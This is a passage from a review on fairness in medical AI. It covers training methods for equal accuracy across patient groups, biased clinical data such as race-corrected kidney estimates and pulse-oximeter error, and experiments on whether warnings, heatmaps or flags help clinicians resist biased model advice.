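| MedGemma 4B, EQPO | 81.8% | 0.322 | 8.5 | 0.072 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
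| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 80.5% | 0.255 | 9.4 | 0.097 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EQPO | 80.8% | 0.265 | 8.9 | 0.045 | 5.6 | 16.8 |

*Gaps are between the best and worst groups, in percentage points except for F1. The last column compares the share of positive diagnoses that were wrong.*

EQPO gave the smallest F1 gap between patient groups of any method on all three models, and overall accuracy rose slightly. However, the accuracy gap hardly changed, and in two of the three models, the reliability of a positive diagnosis differed more between groups than before.

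The accuracy figures overstate how well these models perform. The researchers scored each possible diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question. Most patients don't have most diseases, so a model can be right most of the time by answering "no". An F1 score of about 0.3 better reflects how often the models still miss disease or raise false alarms.

Dai and colleagues also offer a proof that EQPO leads to more equal accuracy across groups than GRPO. The proof assumes that all groups start out about equally accurate, but EQPO is meant to correct unequal accuracy.

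### FairLLaVA: hiding the patient's group from the model

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, CVPR 2026) instead pursues equal accuracy by trying to remove information about race and sex from a model's hidden states. The researchers work mainly on models that write chest X-ray reports. These reports rarely mention race or sex, but software can predict both from the X-ray, so a model can still rely on them. Like Poulain and colleagues, the researchers use low-rank adaptation.

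Each round of training has two steps:

1. A small classifier learns to guess the patient's age group, sex and race from the hidden states.
2. The researchers freeze the classifier and adjust the model so that its hidden states reveal less, while also training it to match radiologists' reports.

The penalty in step 2 compares how well the classifier identifies a patient's group from that patient's hidden states and from another patient's. If the classifier gives the correct group a probability of 90% using the patient's own hidden states and 50% using the other patient's, the penalty is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. The penalty falls to zero when the patient's own hidden states are no more informative about their group than anyone else's.

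The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without this penalty. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and their locations match the radiologist's report. GREEN uses a language model to score clinically significant errors. A perfect score is 100 on both metrics.

| | RadGraph-F1: LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1: FairLLaVA | GREEN: LLaVA-Rad | GREEN: FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
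| Overall score | 29.8 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.3 |
| Age gap | 20.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Race gap | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Sex gap | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Age gap, same race and sex | 10.4 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Race gap, same age and sex | 3.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Sex gap, same age and race | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The last three rows use combined groups, such as White women or Black men, to separate the effects of age, race and sex. All these gaps shrank, but by less than the overall gaps did. For example, the RadGraph-F1 age gap fell by 72% across all patients but by only 29% among patients of the same race and sex.

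These rows give one figure for each characteristic, so they don't show which combination of age, race and sex fares worst. The data could hardly show this, because Bhosale and colleagues list only 51 Hispanic patients in one analysis of the test set, an average of fewer than nine for each combination of sex and three age groups. On a second collection of chest X-rays, from Spain, FairLLaVA barely helped, reducing the age gap in GREEN from 31.5 points to 30.5.

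Bhosale and colleagues rank the models mainly by a combined score:

*equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)*

This rightly keeps a model that is equally bad for everyone from ranking high, but the ranking depends on the units. For sex, the RadGraph-F1 results are 29.8/3.23 = 9.2 for LLaVA-Rad and 28.5/1.47 = 19.4 for FairLLaVA, so FairLLaVA looks twice as good. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLaVA-Rad gets 0.292 and FairLLaVA gets 0.284, which reverses the order. The order also reverses for race, but not for age. A hospital should look at the overall score and the gap separately.

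### Does equality cost accuracy?

Fairness Aware Reward Optimization, the method that Choi and colleagues proposed for training reward models, puts the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in mathematical form. It solves this problem:

*minimise L(r), subject to |qᵢ(r) − qⱼ(r)| ≤ τ for every pair of groups*

*L(r)* is the error of reward model *r* in predicting which answers people prefer, *qᵢ(r)* is its performance for group *i*, and *τ* is the largest performance gap allowed between groups. Lowering *τ* leaves fewer models to choose from, so the smallest possible error either stays the same or rises.

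Choi and colleagues prove that there is a Pareto frontier, a set of models whose error can't be reduced without widening the gap between groups, and whose gap can't be narrowed without increasing error. A model off the frontier can improve on both, so EQPO's small gains in accuracy don't contradict the theory. The proof doesn't establish how much accuracy a model on the frontier would lose for a given gain in fairness, so developers have to measure this for each task.

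The theory also limits how unfair a language model can become when developers train it with the reward model:

*gap after training ≤ gap before training + √(2D)*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The guarantee is loose, because even a small shift of *D* = 0.02 allows the gap to grow by 20 percentage points.

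In one experiment, the method reduced a small Gemma model's bias score on unanswerable questions about stereotypes from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. None of the experiments used clinical tasks, where accuracy could fall more.

### Levelling down

A gap in accuracy can also close because accuracy falls for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that this requires no sophisticated method. A developer could replace some of the better-served group's correct answers with wrong ones.

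In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. They gave patients from small ethnic groups up to ten times the usual weight during training, and report that this reduced the accuracy gap by 69%.

| Ethnicity | Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with weighting |
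|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| Hispanic | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Unknown | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Gap | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

Accuracy did not improve for any group, and it was barely better than guessing in every group. The percentages fit a test set with 76 Hispanic patients, so the fall in their accuracy from 56.6% to 53.9% means two more wrong diagnoses, and most of the reported improvement in fairness comes from those two patients.

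EQPO levelled down in places too. With MedGemma, it improved F1 scores in 25 of 33 comparisons of one patient group on one dataset. But on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, the scores changed as follows:

| Age | GRPO | EQPO |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| 26–50 | 0.262 | 0.186 |
| 51–75 | 0.222 | 0.309 |
| 76 and over | 0.185 | 0.196 |

The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 0.198 to 0.123. If the youngest patients had kept their original score, the gap would have been 0.197.

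A rule requiring equal accuracy could encourage companies to make a model less accurate for some patients. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models the economics of a company that must pay more to improve accuracy for one group than for another. Under such a rule, the company often lowers accuracy substantially for the group whose accuracy costs less to improve and raises it only modestly for the other. Doctors who earn money by using AI may then use it inappropriately, and both groups can end up worse off. This result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but the incentive is plausible.

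Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as an alternative. For example, a hospital could require a model to detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. A developer can't meet that target by making the model worse for anyone. Detection rates may still differ between groups that meet the minimum, so the hospital has to decide how large a gap it will accept.

### Small groups and missing labels

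Small groups make both training and testing noisy. EQPO's smallest collection, of ultrasound cases, has 266 training items out of about 267,000. If the software drew each batch of 512 cases in proportion, an ultrasound case would appear in about every second batch. Suppose a batch includes two cases from a rare group and the model attempts each ten times. With one correct answer out of 20, the average reward is 0.05, and with four it is 0.20. That difference could easily be luck, but it changes the group's weight fourfold. Gu and colleagues had to cap their weights because batches containing only minority patients could push the loss to 30 times its usual level.

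Adding data from the smallest group helps, but slowly. In the theory that Choi and colleagues developed, the sampling error in the fairness guarantee shrinks with the square root of that group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many patients from the group.

These methods also need to know each patient's group, which many medical records don't include. A version of EQPO for such records uses k-means clustering to sort cases by the model's rewards on its ten attempts, then treats each cluster as a patient group. It gives more weight to small clusters with low rewards.

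The clusters matched the patients' real groups only weakly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.109 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). On QoQ-Med3, this version still reduced the F1 gap from 0.092 to 0.072. On MedGemma, it raised the F1 score by 12.5% but widened the gap from 0.080 to 0.107. The paper's summary reports that 12.5% gain alongside a 27.2% improvement in fairness, but the fairness improvement came from a different model, which Dai and colleagues had trained with group labels.

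Finding hard cases is useful in itself, but a case can be hard for reasons unrelated to the patient's group. Dai and colleagues warn that the clusters may reflect the scanner or hospital. A wrong diagnosis in the training data would also produce low rewards, so EQPO might give extra weight to the error.

Bhosale and colleagues suggest using software to predict patients' missing group labels from their X-rays. In their tests, the software recognised sex well but put 27% of patients in the wrong age group on one collection and 20% on the other. Such mistakes can make a gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients in group A and 60% in group B, but a quarter of the patients labelled B actually belong to A. Measured accuracy for B is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%, so the gap appears to be 15 points instead of 20.

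Gu and colleagues treated patients with "unknown" ethnicity as a group of their own, but this doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. Those patients may come from every ethnic group, so even if the model is as accurate for them overall as for other patients, it may be less accurate for some ethnic groups among them.

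## When the medical data or measurements are themselves wrong

Training a model for equal accuracy assumes that the medical records are right. If they contain wrong measurements or misleading labels for one group, a model can match the records equally well for everyone and still lead to worse care for that group.

Prompting and fine-tuning can correct this kind of dataset bias only when the right information exists and someone adds it to the prompt or the training data. For example, developers can easily replace an outdated formula with a newer one, but they cannot supply symptoms that nobody recorded.

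### Kidney function: an outdated rule

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. GFR is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove.

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation estimated GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. For a man with a creatinine level *c* above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

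*estimated GFR = 141 × (c / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black*

One equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR) raised every Black patient's result by 15.9%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* explains that researchers had justified the race term in an earlier equation by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average.

A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. In the US, patients with advanced kidney disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. A White patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine did not, because the multiplier raised the estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*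 reports that Black patients' estimates would have fallen below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

In 2021, researchers published a version of the equation without race, and since June 2022 US transplant programmes have had to use race-neutral estimates for new patients on the waiting list. The researchers also recalculated the other numbers in the equation, so its results differ from what the old equation would give without the multiplier. The table shows the estimates for a 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5.

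| Equation | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2021 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

A prompt that only tells a model to ignore race could therefore produce 18.0, which is the same regardless of race but is not the current estimate. The prompt should name the 2021 equation. Better still, the hospital's software should do the calculation and give the model the result.

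Early chatbots often repeated debunked medical claims about race. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four of them nine questions, five times each. Physicians checked the answers for such claims and found that all four models made some. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race to estimate kidney function (GFR) even when the question didn't mention it. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question gave the patient's race. Deleting race from the prompt would therefore have helped with the lung question but not the kidney one.

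Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, later asked three models to estimate GFR for 20,000 invented patients, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to the answers. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Claude estimated 18 for a White patient, it would typically have estimated about 22 for a matching Black patient.

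These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current models. GPT-4's estimates were also inaccurate in general, averaging 111.7 compared with 92.7 from the 2021 equation. The race multiplier explains less than half of that difference.

Han and colleagues suggest further training as a remedy but did not try it. This bias may be correctable, since the new equation is public and the patient's record already contains all the inputs for it. A developer could check whether the training worked by repeating the test, because a corrected model should have a multiplier close to 1.

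Old records are harder to correct. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) argue in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that simply removing race from a model fails because past corrections remain in the data. For example, a note from 2019 might give a Black patient's race-corrected GFR as 20.9, and instructing the model to ignore race would leave that number unchanged. Developers can recalculate it if the note includes the creatinine level, but that wouldn't change a doctor's past decision not to refer the patient for a transplant. A model fine-tuned on such decisions would learn to repeat them.

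The 2021 equation isn't perfect either. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one study in which removing race left a modest bias and another in which removing it made creatinine-based estimates less accurate. Both studies found that cystatin C, another substance in the blood, was promising for estimating GFR without race. A more accurate estimate may therefore require a different blood test, even if a prompt replaces the rule.

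### Pulse oximeters: a faulty measurement

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light, especially the red. The devices tend to give higher readings on darker skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, cite earlier studies in which the odds of missing low oxygen were between 1.4 and nearly 3 times as high for Black patients as for White patients.

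Those studies compared racial groups, but race is only a rough guide to skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the Covid-19 pandemic, and compared the readings with blood tests.

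At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference matters near a cut-off, and the health service had advised people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the device. They missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often on dark skin as on light skin.

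Suppose two patients both have a true oxygen level of 92%, but the oximeter shows 94% for the light-skinned patient and 95% for the dark-skinned one. A model that applies the official advice tells the light-skinned patient to seek help and the dark-skinned one to keep monitoring at home. The model applies the same rule to both patients, but the oximeter's error carries over into its advice.

A counterfactual test would miss this. If the tester changed the second patient's race from Black to White but left the reading at 95%, the advice would stay the same and the flip rate would be zero. Counterfactual data balancing could make the problem harder to fix, because it would train the model to interpret a reading the same way whatever the patient's skin colour.

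Subtracting a point or two from the oximeter readings of Black patients could reduce the average error, but it wouldn't make the errors less variable. Patwari and colleagues tested this correction on 218,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood tests from US intensive-care units. The readings were too high by an average of 2.6 points for Black patients and 1.6 for White patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, and were larger than 10 points in 8.1% of their readings, compared with 4.9% for White patients.

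Subtracting a fixed number corrects the average error but leaves the extra variation. The table shows what happens when a low reading triggers an alarm. A true oxygen level below 88% counts as low.

| Patients | Reading that triggers the alarm | Low oxygen detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 88.5% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Black | Below 88.5% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| Black | Below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

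Raising the threshold for Black patients brings their detection rate close to that of White patients, but causes more false alarms. No threshold made both rates equal for the two groups. A correction by race would also treat all Black patients alike, although their skin tones vary widely.

A prompt can still make the model's advice safer. For example, it could state that a patient with a reading of 95% may still have low oxygen, and instruct the model to recommend a blood test when the patient's symptoms look worse than the reading suggests. Martin and colleagues similarly advise clinicians to consider other information and to give trends more weight than single readings. Such a prompt changes how the model uses an unreliable reading, but it can't supply the correct value.

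Correcting the oximeter reading itself requires a better device. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* traces the error to the light sources in commercial oximeters and the way manufacturers calibrate the devices. The international standard that Martin and colleagues describe requires tests on only ten people and has no rule about skin tone.

The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends stricter testing, with at least 150 people of varied skin tones. But it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference Martin and colleagues found, and they suggest stricter limits may be necessary.

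### Health costs: the wrong target

The program that used past healthcare costs to measure patients' needs had a different fault. Even if the cost data were accurate, cost could be the wrong thing to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 by showing that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

Suppose two patients are equally ill and need the same care. One has good insurance and lives near a clinic, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other often can't get an appointment, and her care costs $8,000. If a program offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it helps only the patient who already gets more care.

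Fine-tuning a language model on these costs would teach it the same bias. Training reduces the difference between the model's answer and the label, which is $8,000 for the second patient. More training data or a larger model would bring the prediction closer to $8,000, not to what she needs. Leaving out her race wouldn't help much, because her address, insurance and missed appointments also help predict the cost.

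The usual fairness tests could miss the problem too. The model might predict costs equally accurately for Black and White patients, and if it never received the patient's race, changing the race couldn't change its answer. A method that rewards equal accuracy would have nothing to correct, because accuracy would be measured against the wrong label.

If the records contain a better measure of need, such as the number of active illnesses or blood test results, developers can correct this bias by fine-tuning the model to predict that measure instead. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, reports that replacing cost with a better measure substantially increased the share of Black patients whom the program selected for extra care.

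The new label needs checking as well. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so a count of recorded illnesses would also underestimate her needs. Prompting a model to judge need by illness instead of cost could help if the model has her test results, but not if she has never had the tests.

### Missing groups

Records can also contain too few patients from a group to show how a disease or device behaves in that group. Patwari and colleagues had 218,000 pairs of measurements, but no more than ten from Native American patients at each oximeter reading below 87%. They had to leave these readings out when comparing all five racial groups, although low readings matter most.

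Copying other patients' records and changing the label can't fill this gap. If a developer copied White patients' records from this collection and relabelled them as Black, the oximeter readings in the copies would be an average of 1.6 points too high, while the real readings from Black patients were 2.6 points too high. The new dataset would look balanced, but a model trained on it would underestimate the oximeter error for Black patients.

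Rewriting or reweighting cases can't supply missing information about symptoms and outcomes. Rewriting a case about a rash on light skin doesn't show how the rash looks on dark skin, and relabelling a man's heart attack as a woman's doesn't show how women's symptoms differ. Giving more weight to a small group doesn't help if the data has no examples of the disease in that group. A language model can write new cases, but it has to base them on what it has already learned.

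A prompt can supply missing medical knowledge if that knowledge exists somewhere else. For example, if dermatologists have described how a rash looks on dark skin, retrieval can add the description to the prompt. If nobody has studied the question, researchers have to collect new data.

This has happened with estimates of kidney function. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that one European equation came from a study with no Black patients, and that studies behind other equations typically left out people with cancer. In India, early data suggested that the 2009 equation overestimated GFR, but few researchers had checked. In *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population*, a hospital in Chandigarh measured GFR directly in 412 people and compared the results with estimates from ten equations. Measurements like these provide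 a correct answer to train or test a model against.

New data can also contain errors. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin. Adding more photographs of dark skin could therefore add more wrong diagnoses, unless the developers confirm the diagnoses another way, such as with a biopsy.

Until the data exist, a hospital can restrict what the model does. It might use the model to draft notes for all patients but not to diagnose rashes in groups for whom nobody has tested it. Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that makes no mistakes on 30 patients could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 patients without a mistake. However, restricting the model also deprives patients in the excluded group of any benefit it would have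 given them.

### Should a fair model ignore a patient's group?

A fair model sometimes has to take group membership into account. Removing race was the remedy for the kidney equation, but ignoring skin tone leaves the oximeter's error in place. Even when the finished model should ignore race, developers may need to know patients' race to find the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the bias in the cost-based program without knowing which patients were Black.

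Wang and colleagues offer a way to test whether a model can tell these situations apart. Half of their 16,000 questions require treating two groups differently, and the other half require treating them the same. They calculate two scores:

*difference awareness = A / N*

*contextual awareness = A / (A + F)*

*N* is the number of questions where the groups should be treated differently, *A* is how many of those the model gets right, and *F* is how many times it treats groups differently when it shouldn't. With 100 questions of each kind, a model that ignores every group difference scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always picks the group a difference would favour could score 1 for difference awareness but only 100/200 = 0.5 for contextual awareness.

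GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on common fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Debiasing prompts lowered difference awareness, while prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised it but lowered contextual awareness. The wording changed how readily the models treated groups differently, but did not make them better at identifying when they should.

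Those models date from 2024, and the questions weren't medical. Newer models may have the opposite problem. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. Most of the models usually chose a Black or Hispanic child over a White one. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the US, so the answer reflects a real average. But much of that difference comes from factors such as income and access to healthy food, which were equal in the question.

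Information about a patient's group can still improve predictions. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compared one model for all patients with separate models for Black and White patients. The shared model consistently underestimated the risk that Black patients' kidney disease would get worse, while the separate models' predictions were accurate on average for each group. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), language models also made better predictions overall when given patients' demographics. However, the gain may have come from unreliable shortcuts, and the gaps by race and gender grew in one dataset.

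With separate models for Black and White patients, it's unclear which to use for a patient with one Black and one White parent. Also, if Black patients' disease gets worse faster because they receive poorer care, the model for Black patients may treat the effects of that care as fixed traits of the patients.

When race stands in for something doctors can measure, it is usually better to measure that directly. A model that interprets oxygen readings would do better with the patient's skin tone and oximeter type than with their race, and a model that assesses kidney function could do better with a cystatin C result.

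## Whether warnings help people catch biased advice

A hospital that hasn't corrected a model's bias can still add a disclaimer for the model's users. Disclaimers cost almost nothing and can be added to any model, but they help only if clinicians can correct for the bias themselves.

### The argument against relying on a disclaimer

The argument has three premises:

1. A disclaimer leaves the output unchanged, so it can reduce bias only if people change their decisions.
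2. To correct biased advice without also rejecting good advice, people need to know which outputs are biased and in which direction.
3. Bias is a difference in how a model treats two patients, and the output for one patient doesn't show how the model would have treated the other.

A warning leaves clinicians to correct the model's bias themselves, so it does little if they reconsider only a few recommendations. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same medical needs, and a model recommends a scan for 600 patients in group A but only 500 in group B. Unbiased clinicians would scan 600 in each. Now suppose a warning makes clinicians replace 10% of the model's recommendations, chosen at random, with their own unbiased judgement. In group B they reconsider about 100 patients, including about 10 of the 100 whom the model wrongly left out. Group B then gets about 510 scans, so the gap between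 the groups falls only from 10 percentage points to about 9.

If clinicians replace a share *r* of the recommendations in this way, then

*gap after the warning = (1 − r) × gap before*

They would have to replace half of the model's recommendations to halve the gap, and 90% to reduce it to one point, which would leave the model contributing very little.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that clinicians are unbiased. They may have a gap of their own, like the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency opioid study. If clinicians with that gap replaced 10% of the recommendations from a model whose gap was 10 points in the same direction, the overall gap would grow slightly, to 10.1 points.

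A general notice also doesn't help clinicians choose which recommendations to replace, because it applies equally to all of them. A clinician who trusts every answer a little less will reject some good advice along with the bad. A model's own disclaimers would be more informative if they appeared mostly on bad answers. But *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

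The lack of a comparison patient is probably the hardest problem. A nurse using DeepSeek V3.1, which tended to rate women as less urgent in the triage audit, would see only the urgency level for the woman she is treating. She could run the case again with the patient changed to a man, but a single changed answer might be noise, like many of those in the pain audit by Young and Matthews.

The nurse could still notice a level that was plainly wrong for her patient. But many biased recommendations are reasonable when seen alone. A doctor could defend either ordering a scan for a borderline headache or waiting. If the model recommends scans for wealthy patients and waiting for poor ones, each recommendation may look acceptable, and the bias appears only when someone compares the totals for the two groups.

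These premises don't prove that disclaimers are useless. A clinician who judged every case well and never followed bad advice would correct the model's bias without knowing it was there. Experiments are needed to find out how close people come to this.

### Experiments that tested a warning

The most direct tests of a general warning come from the University of Deusto in Spain. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students and online volunteers to imagine they were clinicians. The participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictional disease by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures. It was wrong about all ten pictures with one 60-to-40 mix of colours and right about the rest. The participants then judged 25 more pictures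 without the AI.

In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither statement. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
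| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

*Errors on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.*

In experiment 2, the general warning cut errors by about 40% while the AI was giving advice, a much larger effect than in the scan example. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test in experiment 3, the warning made almost no difference at that stage. People who read the warning and received AI advice made eight times as many errors as people without AI.

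Vicente and Matute conclude from experiment 3 that the warning stopped people from continuing to make the AI's mistakes once the AI was off. They base this on the finding that the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other (15% against 24%). They also report that stressing the AI's errors worked better than stressing its accuracy, although those two groups in experiment 1 did not differ significantly.

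Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to keep participants from repeating them. In experiment 3, 81% of the unwarned participants who used the AI reported noticing errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at 19%, close to the true 17%. The group still made errors on about a third of the pictures where the AI was wrong.

A warning should have worked easily in this task, because the correct answer was visible on the screen and people without the AI were right 96% of the time. A clinician deciding whether a headache needs a scan can't see the answer. The AI's bias also concerned a type of picture rather than a group of patients, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a warning would narrow a gap between groups.

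A survey about chatbot advice provides weaker evidence. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for the eight without one. These ranges don't isolate the disclaimer's effect, because the answers also differed in topic, accuracy and tone. The 89% came from an answer that dismissed heartburn as never dangerous. Most participants recognised that this advice was inaccurate, and they may have wanted a second opinion for that reason rather than because of the disclaimer.

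### Experiments that tested other safeguards

Two larger studies measured how much biased advice influences clinicians. Neither tested a disclaimer, but their results help show how much influence a disclaimer would have to counteract.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. For each patient, an AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the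 X-ray the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, such as low-density bones in older patients. Jabbour told MDedge, for *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that clinicians also chose the right treatment less often with the biased model (55.1% of the time) than without AI (70.3%).

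With the biased model, the heatmaps appeared to improve accuracy by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the accuracy lost. Explanations therefore didn't reliably offset the bias in this study, but they may still have had some effect.

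A heatmap is more specific than a disclaimer because it concerns the patient being diagnosed. If even heatmaps didn't reliably protect clinicians from biased advice, a general notice seems unlikely to. However, clinicians have to interpret a heatmap. A sentence such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" would be easier to use, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test one.

Expertise only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably led the radiologists to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Training in the use of AI doesn't fully protect clinicians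 either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained physicians scored about 14 points lower when a language model's advice contained errors.

How a model words its advice can make more difference. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental-health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might become violent, and randomly varied the men's race and religion.

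Some participants received advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to suggest contacting the police more often for African American and Muslim men. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 short sentences created this bias. The advice was either a recommendation to contact the police or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of calling the police to about 40%.

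| Advice from the biased model | African American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men of unstated religion | When the model advised or flagged, compared with when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians and people without clinical training showed no significant bias without AI, but both groups did when the biased model recommended an action. With flags, neither group showed a significant bias.

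The evidence is strong that clinicians relied less on flags than on recommendations, because the confidence intervals in the last column don't overlap (0.57 to 1.33 for flags and 1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations). It is less certain that flags reduced the racial gap, because the intervals for that gap overlap widely (0.76 to 1.65 for flags and 1.06 to 2.25 for recommendations).

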